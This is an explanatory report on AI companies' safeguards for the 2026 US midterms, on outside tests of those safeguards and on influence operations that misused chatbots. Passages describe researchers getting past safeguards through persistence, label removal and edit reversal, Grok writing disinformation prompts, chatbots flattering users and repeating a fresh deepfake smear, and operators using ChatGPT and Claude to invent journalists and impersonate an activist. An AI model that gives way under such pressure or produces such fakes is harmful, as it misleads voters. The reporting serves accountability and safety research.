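Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, uses 250,000 conversations from one recent week to estimate how often people make bad requests, which tests of Claude's responses don't measure. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%. In a sample of 250,000, that is about five conversations, or one for about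 every 250 conversations about elections.

A count of five is too small to give a precise rate, and the true rate could easily be twice or half as high. But it suggests that very few ordinary users of Claude.ai were trying to interfere with the election. The count is a poor measure of influence operations, because a single operator can produce hundreds of posts in a few conversations. An operator might also use the API, which an analysis of Claude.ai leaves out, or make the requests look ordinary.

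### Where the chatbots got their voting information

Anthropic's first safeguard against wrong deadlines and polling places was a banner in Claude.ai. It appeared when a user asked about registration, polling places, election dates or what was on the ballot, and it pointed to TurboVote, a website run by the nonpartisan nonprofit Democracy Works. The sample banner also warned that Claude's information might be out of date, according to Bernard. Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil's elections.

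A banner doesn't change the model's own answer. If Claude gives the wrong deadline, the user has to click the banner to find the correct one. In October, Anthropic planned to change the answers themselves. According to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026), American users who asked practical questions about voting would, from later that month, get answers drawn directly from Democracy Works' database of state and local election sources. Anthropic also said it would add live results.

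OpenAI had announced much the same thing on 27 May. Democracy Works compiles its information with state and local election officials and watches for changes during the election period. When someone asks how to register or where to vote, ChatGPT displays this information and links to official sources so the user can check it. On 20 October OpenAI reported that this was working in the United States in multiple languages.

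OpenAI made an agreement with the Associated Press, the news agency whose vote counts many American newsrooms rely on. Once the polls close, ChatGPT shows the agency's live counts for elections in the United States and Brazil. In 2024 it mostly sent people elsewhere for results. Users can now get counts directly in ChatGPT, at a time when the model's training data contains nothing about the outcome and false claims of victory may be spreading online. The counts are unofficial, and OpenAI reminds users that election officials are the authority on certified results.

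Taking facts from a maintained database is probably the best protection either company had against wrong voting information, because answers no longer depend on the model's training data or its interpretation of rules that vary by state. But the protection came late. Some states close voter registration about a month before an election, so their deadlines had passed by mid-October. People who asked Claude about registration in September could rely only on the banner, a web search and what the model had learned in training. A database of voting rules also doesn't help people find out where candidates for county judge stand on bail.

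Anthropic found that people rarely asked Claude directly whom or what to vote for. Such requests made up about 0.01% of US conversations, or around 25 in the sample. Users more often asked for information that could help them decide for themselves, such as a candidate's position on an issue. The accuracy of those answers depended on the model and on what it found on the web, and outside researchers spent much of 2026 testing how accurate such answers were.

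### Cartoons instead of photographs

In 2024 OpenAI's main defense against fake election pictures was to refuse requests for images of the leading candidates. By October 2026 it had also begun stylizing images that depict election interference or might discourage people from voting. If a user asks for a photograph of masked men carrying ballot boxes out of a polling station, ChatGPT can still draw the scene, but the result looks like a cartoon, so people are less likely to mistake it for evidence of a real event. Posting the cartoon to frighten voters away from the polls still breaks OpenAI's rules.

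OpenAI argues that this approach leaves room for illustration and social commentary. A newspaper cartoonist or a civics teacher gets a usable picture instead of a refusal. Stylization can stop someone who wants to deceive only if OpenAI's system recognizes that the rule applies to the request. A picture of hundreds of people queuing in the rain outside a school gym has no obvious connection with voting until somebody adds a caption about a five-hour wait at the polls. OpenAI's description of the rule also mentions only scenes of interference and scenes that might discourage voting, not ordinary pictures of candidates, who are the usual subject of deepfakes.

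### Watermarks and signed metadata

OpenAI uses two different provenance markers for the photorealistic images that ChatGPT does make. The older one in its products follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Metadata in the image file records where the picture came from, and the tool that made the image adds a cryptographic signature to this record. Anyone with the right software can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record.

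Signed metadata is attached to the image file, so it doesn't survive a screenshot. The phone saves the same picture in a new file without the original record, and checking that file doesn't produce a failure because it has no signature to verify.

SynthID, a watermarking system that Google developed and OpenAI adopted in May, makes slight changes to the picture itself that people cannot see but a detector can find. A screenshot copies these changes, and OpenAI says the watermark can survive screenshots and other transformations. Using both the watermark and metadata is more useful than using either alone, because the metadata gives a fuller history if the file is intact, and the watermark may still identify the picture as AI-made if it is not. OpenAI's checking website looks for both. OpenAI concedes on its help page, as Bernard reported, that a determined person can strip the markers from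 an image.

A detector looks for one particular signal. If it finds none, the image could be a genuine photograph, an AI image whose signal somebody removed, or an AI image from a program that never added one, and the detector cannot tell these apart. Finding OpenAI's watermark is strong evidence that an image came from OpenAI, but not finding it is very weak evidence that the image is real. People may mistake a negative result for proof that an image is authentic. OpenAI says that provenance tools are not a complete solution.

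The markers also help only if somebody checks for them. Few people will upload a picture from their feed to a checking website, so most of the benefit depends on social media companies. In his March letters, Warner asked those companies to screen uploads for markers, build their own detectors for fakes without markers, and keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. OpenAI offered to work with any company that wanted to use the markers in deciding what political content to recommend. By June, according to Bernard, Meta had said it would identify AI-made posts by their C2PA metadata, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot.

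OpenAI also backed two bills in Congress. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-made content about federal candidates. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard observed that neither bill appears to put any burden on the companies whose models make the content.

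### What campaigns may do

Campaigns are legitimate users who want to persuade people on a large scale, and the two companies treat them differently. OpenAI bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including images and video, even if the message is true. A campaign may use ChatGPT for work that a person directs, such as internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation, compliance and administration. OpenAI started showing ads in some of its products earlier in the year, and it refuses political ones.

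The rules Anthropic described in April mostly prohibit deception. In 2024 its usage policy had prohibited all campaigning. By 2026 Anthropic classed requests for campaign content as legitimate in its own test, so refusing them would lower Claude's score. It still prohibits some techniques, including the psychological targeting of voters that appears in the July test scenarios.

If a candidate for a state legislature wanted five hundred accurate emails, each adapted to a different neighborhood, OpenAI's rule would seem to forbid it. Anthropic's rule would seem to allow it, as long as the emails did not deceive anyone or exploit voters' psychological profiles. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce, because the company can see volume in its own records but often cannot tell whether a claim about a local road project is true. It also addresses the worry that AI makes mass persuasion too cheap. But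 it burdens honest campaigns, probably most heavily the small ones that cannot afford a writer. Anthropic's approach spares those campaigns but requires its staff and classifiers to identify deception, which is much harder than measuring volume, and people will accuse them of political bias.

OpenAI's rule is also less clear than it looks. Bernard found that the company's formal usage policy banned any use for political campaigning, even though its election plan allowed campaigns to use ChatGPT for a range of everyday tasks. A campaign worker who read only the formal policy would think translating a leaflet was forbidden. OpenAI did not say in either the May plan or the October update how many messages make a campaign "scaled."

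### Help for the people who run elections

OpenAI's plan also included help securing election systems, which Anthropic's April plan did not. In May, OpenAI offered registered makers of voting systems two cybersecurity products from a program called Daybreak. Codex Security searches a developer's code for weaknesses, confirms they are real and helps fix them. Trusted Access for Cyber lets people whose identity OpenAI has verified use its most advanced models, which could be dangerous if misused, for defensive work. By October, OpenAI had given state election authorities special access for free and was working with companies that sell services to election offices.

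The offer came after the federal government had cut its own free help. The program's value is hard to judge because OpenAI did not say in the October update how many manufacturers or states had accepted, or what they had found. Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model to selected partners, including some in the US government, but as of June it had announced nothing specifically for elections, according to Bernard.

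Among the other large companies, Google had the broadest measures by June. It put SynthID watermarks on the output of all its generative products, offered politicians a tool that finds AI likenesses of them on YouTube, and linked to official sources in election searches. It did not explain what stops people from making deceptive political images with its AI tools. Microsoft had made several promises about political deepfakes before the 2024 elections but had apparently not updated them for the midterms. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had no clear election policies.

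## How the safeguards did in outside tests, February to October 2026

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested whether chatbots would endorse false election claims, whether AI tools would make fake evidence for those claims, and whether chatbots could tell that the evidence was fake. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix he had feared chatbots would become a new channel for conspiracy theories because they flatter users and tend to give in under pressure.

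### Conspiracy theories

The researchers posed as people who sympathized with election conspiracy theories, drawing on the biographies and social media feeds of real election deniers (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). They put familiar false claims to six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. These included claims that voting machines are rigged, that noncitizens vote in large numbers, and that fake ballots turn up after the polls close. When a chatbot disagreed, the researchers kept pressing, partly with arguments from X, but all six chatbots continued to reject every claim.

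The chatbots still flattered users, often praising their patriotism or sympathizing with their suspicion before explaining why the claim was false. Norden said several studies have found that this works better on suspicious people than a blunt correction.

The details were less reliable. Half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude correctly described the checks that make this implausible. But it added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, but a suspicious user who noticed it might distrust the rest of the answer. One answer in three had misleading citations or broken links, though the chatbots were only partly to blame for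 the links, since many led to Justice Department and CISA pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

Fact-checkers have been answering these claims for years, so the chatbots had plenty of material to draw on. But when a rumor starts on election night, there is little reliable information about it yet. Norden expects new rumors to repeat old themes, and he is probably right about stories of ballots arriving in the night. A new lie about one candidate for Congress is harder for chatbots to answer, because nobody has debunked anything like it before.

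NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also judged that the chatbots had done surprisingly well.

### Fake evidence

The Brennan Center's researchers next asked chatbots to help them fake evidence for the same conspiracy theories. All the chatbots gave general advice on making it convincing. When the researchers asked for a hundred prompts for image and video tools, most refused because this would spread disinformation. Grok wrote all hundred. In an early run it noted that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. In later runs it wrote the prompts without mentioning this.

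Norden and Harris (2026) concluded in *The Second AI Election* that people could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular models. Every image, video and audio tool the researchers tried produced at least some convincing fakes, including staged scenes of ballot fraud, a fictional raid on a voter registration drive, and a forged federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added official seals without being asked. Because the researchers were trying hard to get fakes, the study doesn't measure how often the safeguards would fail for an ordinary user.

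ChatGPT's behavior depended on which version the researchers used. The slower version, which works through a request before answering, would make a forged Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional. It refused to remove the label, but the faster version removed it.

Other tools made most of a scene but left out the incriminating detail. A tool from Runway, an AI image and video company, replaced the ballots in one picture with ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini then reversed the change. Ahmed argued that refusing might sometimes be better than making a substitution that anyone can undo.

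In the last part of the study, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether the images were real. Most got this wrong, even with images they had made themselves. Some connected the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers. This matters on election day, when a voter who sees a fake picture of trouble at a polling place may ask a chatbot whether it is real.

A California law that took effect on 2 August requires AI companies to put provenance markers in the images their tools make and to offer free detection tools. It lets each company use markers that other companies' tools can't read. After the law took effect, Norden said, Gemini was the only chatbot in the tests that checked the metadata, and its answers improved. It also made more limited claims, reporting what the metadata showed and telling the user to look for other evidence. *Chatbots Still Bad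 at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October that most chatbots still weren't looking for the markers.

### The October rerun

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the spring image requests on six image generators in October. All six had made fake election material in the spring, and only OpenAI had clearly improved. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, but it now consistently answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons. OpenAI had also closed the gap between ChatGPT's faster and slower versions. The faster one drew the forged memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused to make it.

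These results are outside evidence that image stylization worked on the kind of scene OpenAI designed it for. Norden's team contacted all the major AI companies the day it published the study, and he said they were receptive. OpenAI may have acted because of the study, but nobody has shown that it did.

Two companies had made convincing fakes easier to create. Meta AI had refused in April to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting, but it now produced one, with some garbled text. Gemini's images looked more realistic than before and no longer carried a visible watermark. They still had an invisible one, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The other three generators had changed little. The comparison excluded Anthropic because Claude doesn't make images.

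A few days later OpenAI got a much worse result. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested OpenAI's new image generator with false claims about midterm candidates. NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that the generator made images conveying the claims in 80% of cases.

Both results can be right, because the Brennan Center asked for scenes of fraud and forged official documents, while NewsGuard asked for pictures about candidates, which OpenAI's stylization rule doesn't mention. They may also have tested different generators, since NewsGuard used a new one. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had protected the voting process much better than it had protected the candidates.

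In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that popular image tools, including ChatGPT Plus and Midjourney, created election disinformation in 41% of cases, well below the NewsGuard figure. The two groups used different requests, so the difference doesn't show that image generators got worse.

### Wrong answers about voting

Several groups counted how often chatbots got election facts wrong. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* gives an early figure for five models, including Claude and GPT-4. States United twice tested ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google search. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The latest figure comes from the nonprofit Innovating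 for the Public Good (IFPG). The Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for IFPG, and McQue reported the results for NPR.

| Where the figure appears | When | What the testers asked about | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | Early 2024 | Elections | About half |
| States United | September and October 2025 | Common voter questions, six states | ChatGPT 8.2%, Google 6.9% |
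| States United | January and February 2026 | Common voter questions, three states | 0% |
| Bloomberg, on Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Elections, as part of a news test | Nearly 36% |
| Hendrix, on the Brennan Center | February to August 2026 | Conspiracy theories | About one in three |
| Bot Mutiny, on IFPG | October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9%, including outdated answers |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the testers asked about different things. A registration deadline is a single fact that a chatbot can look up, while an answer about a conspiracy theory may contain a dozen claims, any of which can be wrong.

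The 0% also needs some care, because at least 79 of the 402 answers behind it were bare lists of links, which make no claims that could be false. Google had stopped writing summaries for many election searches partway through the study. Many correct answers were also incomplete. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time. Arizona, where at least nine people had declared, was the worst case. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of answers about polling places but in only 33.6% of answers to other questions. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that for elections, chatbots should connect people directly to sources such as the site where they can register.

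Forum AI used a much stricter standard and failed 90% of the election answers for problems with accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of all the answers must have failed only for bias or sourcing, which are harder to judge. Grok had the highest rate of factual errors, at nearly 52%, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

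IFPG's results were the most worrying for Anthropic. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across all seven chatbots, 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into voting on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. The chatbots also tended to use less trustworthy sources when the researchers repeated opponents' attacks on candidates.

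Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through the API. IFPG answered that an internal comparison had found Claude's API and web answers to be similar. Anthropic's objection has some merit, because its voting banner appears only on Claude.ai, where the company was also adding official voting data that month. But voters who use Claude through another company's product may also lack those safeguards.

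OpenAI and Google made the same complaint when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested their models on other kinds of misinformation. Google said Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. Full Fact pointed out that outsiders can't tell which version of a model people get in a company's app.

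### Why Anthropic's own scores were higher

Anthropic reported nearly perfect scores on single election requests, while IFPG found Claude wrong about voting a third of the time. Both results can be true because Anthropic tested whether Claude declined harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones. A reply that gave a user the wrong registration deadline would still count as help with a legitimate request. The Anthropic test closest to IFPG's measured only whether Claude searched the web.

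The even-handedness scores of about 95% are compatible with Forum AI's findings for a similar reason. Anthropic compared the help Claude gave to opposing sides, while Forum AI judged answers to questions about the news. Claude could write equally good essays for and against a border wall and still lean left when it explains last week's immigration debate.

All of Anthropic's scores are for text. The Brennan Center found that every chatbot it tested resisted conspiracy theories in text, and the worst failures in the outside tests involved images.

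Persistence explains some of the remaining difference. NPR asked five chatbots for advice on New York races, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three messages, some of which said the user was in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. No chatbot gave a list to the independent, and Gemini refused all three. A test that scored only the first answer would have passed all five chatbots. NPR's test is closer to Anthropic's long-conversation tests, in which Anthropic's models scored around 90%, than to its single-request tests.

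The companies and the testers also disagreed about what counted as a failure. Aciman said Claude's lists answered the criteria in NPR's messages, and that Anthropic had recently updated Claude.ai's instructions to improve its replies to requests for voting advice. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the experiment was designed to get a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that any rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time."

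Evans is probably right about ordinary use, because a voter who insists on a list and gets one has not deceived anybody. Ahmed's standard makes more sense for forged documents. Someone who wants to spread a fake memo needs to get it only once and can then copy it as often as they like.

### Limits of the tests

Some of the tests were small. NPR used three invented voters in one state, enough to show that a refusal can fail but not how often that would happen to real voters. Answers can also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT team that was studying these differences and thought it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

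Results also go out of date quickly. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats one of its audits weeks later will probably get different answers, because companies update their models and new reporting appears online. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six companies' default models with 2,400 English and Spanish prompts about voting in ten states. It came out on 3 September and covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic had already published election scores for Sonnet 5 in July.

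Testing can change the results. After NPR ran its propaganda test and showed Microsoft the searches that had gone wrong, those searches stopped producing an AI summary. This makes people who type the same words safer, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft fixed the problem for similar searches.

The image tests also can't show how much harm the fakes would do. EconoTimes noted that they measure how generators respond to requests, not how many voters saw such material or whether it affected their choices. A generator that refuses most requests could still do more harm than one that refuses none, if millions of people share one of its fakes and few see the other's.

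## Influence campaigns and AI-made political content before the vote

On 8 October, less than four weeks before the vote, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts used in covert influence operations, one run from Iran and one from Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark. The Iranian operators wrote about the war between the United States and Iran and, to a lesser degree, about American politics, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Russians worked in Latin America. Although neither operation was mainly about the midterms, the two cases show what a chatbot maker's threat intelligence team can find and how long an operation can run before the team stops it.

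### Seven invented journalists

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes seven authors whom the operators made up. One was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly an American freelance writer, whose columns warned Americans about the consequences of the war. Most of the seven were presented as Americans, though Noah Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand. The operators opened social media accounts for several of them and had ChatGPT write a professional biography for another, Michael Harrison. An editor who looked up one of these names could find earlier articles, a biography and several profiles that seemed to confirm each other.

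The operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to check it against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. After approving ChatGPT's suggested changes, they asked for an email pitching the piece to the editor. They typed most of their instructions in Persian and hid their location with VPNs, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

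OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets. The earliest dated from July 2025, and the articles became more frequent in March 2026, after the war began. One column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organization that had sent the paper articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought the column suited his readers and did not check who Hoskins was, because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice had not known who Hoskins was either, and later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

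The articles were not necessarily false. Mina points out that an article could make a legitimate criticism of American policy while deceiving readers about who was making it. Fact-checkers would have little to correct in such a piece. It would also be hard to detect with a classifier, because real freelancers also ask ChatGPT to polish a column and write to an editor. OpenAI, however, could see the instructions behind the articles, including the requests for biographies of people who didn't exist.

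Investigators could also have started from either of two clues outside ChatGPT. Meta had come across the name Michael Harrison in March, when it stopped an Iranian influence campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The account information that social media companies display also showed activity from Iran on some of Hoskins's profiles.

### How far the articles traveled

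One of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook, and some promoted the articles on their own social media accounts. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, a British site that has since taken down their author pages. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without staff review. These figures indicate how many people the articles could have reached, not how many read them.

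The same operators also wrote batches of comments in English and Persian for social media, including more than two dozen series of hostile replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Hardly anyone responded, and most comments got a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators counted the views of the posts they had commented on, which made the work look far more successful than it was.

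OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2 on the IO Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond where it started. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm running the campaign for a client, but could not identify them.

OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August and passed information to the authorities, but the latest article appeared in October. An editor may have held on to an older submission, or the operators may have switched to another company's model. OpenAI's public report came more than a month after the last ban and did not name the outlets that had published the articles, so reporters had to identify them. OpenAI's monitoring caught the operation, but the first articles had appeared about a year before OpenAI banned the last accounts.

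### The Russian office reports

The Russians mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, including reports to an unknown superior about what they had done. These reports gave OpenAI a description of the operation in the operators' own words. Linvill compared the operators to anyone who uses AI to work faster, though in their case using it helped get them caught.

According to these reports, the operators ran the Social Research Center, which posed as a research group studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They controlled it through a fake persona, Mia Clark, and hired local people, who interviewed experts and wrote studies without knowing they worked for Russians. Much of what the center published was apparently these employees' own research, so an AI-text detector would have found little in it. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Some of the work also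 seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

For the operation's most successful hoax, the operators say they emailed schools in May 2026, posing as a regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. The story reached Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

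OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, its first such rating for an operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating rests partly on public press coverage. The operators' own claims are weaker evidence because they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI did not name the group behind the operation but saw signs of a connection to an organization known as Politology or La Compania, which earlier reporting had described as a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency targeted the 2016 US election.

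OpenAI saw much more of the Russians' activity because they used ChatGPT to write their reports. They also used it to make some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but this was a minority of the work.

### Other operations the two companies found

OpenAI had exposed another Russian operation on 25 August. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website published copied academic work under the wrong names, along with an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The audience seems to have been small. OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which then acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

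OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese network that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centers for higher household electricity costs in the United States. Probably fake accounts posted the comments on X with links to real news stories about electricity prices. The network also addressed tariffs. OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread meaningfully.

Anthropic's September threat report included several cases connected with Iran. In one, Mina recounts, an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who didn't know the activist was being impersonated. Private messages like these would be very hard for outside researchers to find, but Anthropic could see the instruction to imitate a real person and the posts the operator had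 supplied.

By October OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. It concluded that operations that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The Iranian articles and comments fit that pattern. But all 30 operations used OpenAI's models and were detected by OpenAI, so they may not be typical of influence operations in general.

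### The Talarico video

The Texas Senate race was close and could have decided which party controlled the Senate. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in the state, a video appeared on X in which a man claiming to be a former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, of assaulting him when Talarico was a teacher.

Shalev (2026) reported in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, an issue of a partisan newsletter, that the X account dated from September and used a real man's name and photograph. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. The man whose identity the operators had stolen told Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, that the person in the video was "not me." The San Antonio police had no report of such an assault.

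More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Shalev (2026) wrote on election day, in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, that the count had passed 1.3 million. Most of the views therefore came before the suspension.

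Graphika, a social network analysis company, concluded within a day that the video was very likely a deepfake and attributed it with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. Other independent researchers also linked it to the group. Storm-1516 has often published videos of fake whistleblowers, and in 2024 it spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported that the group had made false claims about three Democratic Senate candidates by 2 November.

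The video was part of a wider campaign. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026), Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on their chambers' intelligence committees, told Politico that Russia was trying to discredit candidates for Congress. Some of the material used celebrity deepfakes to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. On 28 October, 95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) described videos that misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates.

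Warner and Himes had an obvious interest in exposing attacks on their own party, but they had just come from a classified briefing, and Graphika reached its conclusion about the Talarico video separately. The federal agencies said much less. By the night before the election, Shalev had looked for a statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or CISA, but found none.

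OpenAI or Anthropic could have caught the video's makers only if the makers had used ChatGPT or Claude. Claude doesn't make video. The makers might have asked a chatbot to write the script, but a short speech is easy to write by hand. If they used an open-weight video model on their own computers, no AI company had a record of it. X had much better evidence, since it could see a month-old account under a stolen name and fifteen bots sharing its video at the same moment.

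### What a data void did to the chatbots

The morning after the video came out, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini repeated the lie, as did the AI Overview above Google's search results, which cited pages that did not mention it. Google and Microsoft did not answer NewsGuard's requests for comment.

A day earlier there had been nothing to find on the subject, because the accusation did not exist. Once the video was out, the first pages to match a question about it were posts that spread the claim or reacted to it. A chatbot that searches the web at that moment finds several pages that agree with each other and none that disagree, a situation known as a data void. The void starts to close when reporters and fact-checkers publish their own accounts, which took roughly a day for the Talarico video.

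The question itself was also hard to answer well. In a narrow sense somebody had accused Talarico, so a chatbot could correctly answer "yes" and still leave the user with a false belief. A useful answer would have explained that the accusation came from a single video on a month-old X account and that nobody had confirmed it.

This helps explain why chatbots did badly here after doing well in the Brennan Center's tests. Those tests used conspiracy theories that fact-checkers had been debunking for years, while the accusation against Talarico was new, even though Storm-1516 had used nearly the same story against Walz.

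Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, used to direct the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the federal office that lost most of its role in the cuts. She argues that chatbots have become a new way for Russia to launder propaganda, because a claim has more authority in a chatbot's answer than in a post. She thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. It may just have benefited from them, as Russian propaganda benefited earlier from search engines on topics with few good sources.

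Her account gives results only for Google's and Microsoft's products. It does not show whether ChatGPT and Claude answered correctly, repeated the claim or were not tested. Both can search the web, so a data void could affect them in the same way.

Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. The same warnings would also appear on true stories in their first hours, including real accusations against politicians. That drawback seems acceptable close to an election, since the user can ask again the next day.

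An AI company can catch this sort of failure without finding the Russians responsible. Its staff only have to notice a rumor spreading on social media, ask their own chatbot the obvious questions about it and correct the answers. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September, but their tools were still repeating the claim almost 24 hours after the video appeared.

### Legal advertising made with AI

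American campaigns and party committees also used AI, usually under their own names. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-made ads worth more than $137 million, an average of over $600,000 each. Few foreign operators could spend close to that much to reach American voters. Most voters who saw AI-made political material probably saw it in legal domestic ads, though they may not have known that AI had made it.

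Political ads on American television have to name their sponsor, so viewers can find out who is trying to persuade them. The Iranian operators went to great trouble to hide who they were. Rules on disclosing the use of AI differ from state to state. An AI label can show that a scene wasn't filmed, but not whether the claim it illustrates is true.

An election war room can do little about such ads. If a party committee makes one with OpenAI's tools, the company may see the request and could refuse it or suspend the account under its ban on scaled campaign messaging. But the committee's advertising agency can use another company's video generator, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can take an ad off television. Anthropic has even less reason to step in, because it treats ordinary requests for campaign material as legitimate, and using Claude to help write a harsh but accurate script doesn't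 break its rules.

Deceptive ads are harder to judge, because a staff member in San Francisco would have to decide whether an invented scene of a candidate is satire, fair exaggeration or a lie.

### More attacks by hackers with AI

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all the ones it had seen.

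That same autumn, a Chinese-speaking attacker used Claude agents and an AI security-testing tool against South Korean banks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of BleepingComputer's reporting. Researchers found records of the attacker's Claude sessions in folders the attacker had left open on the internet.

The British warning and the attack on the banks matter for elections because county offices run many of the same kinds of systems as other organizations, often with less money to protect them, and had lost much of their federal help. Neither is evidence that anyone attacked an American election office.

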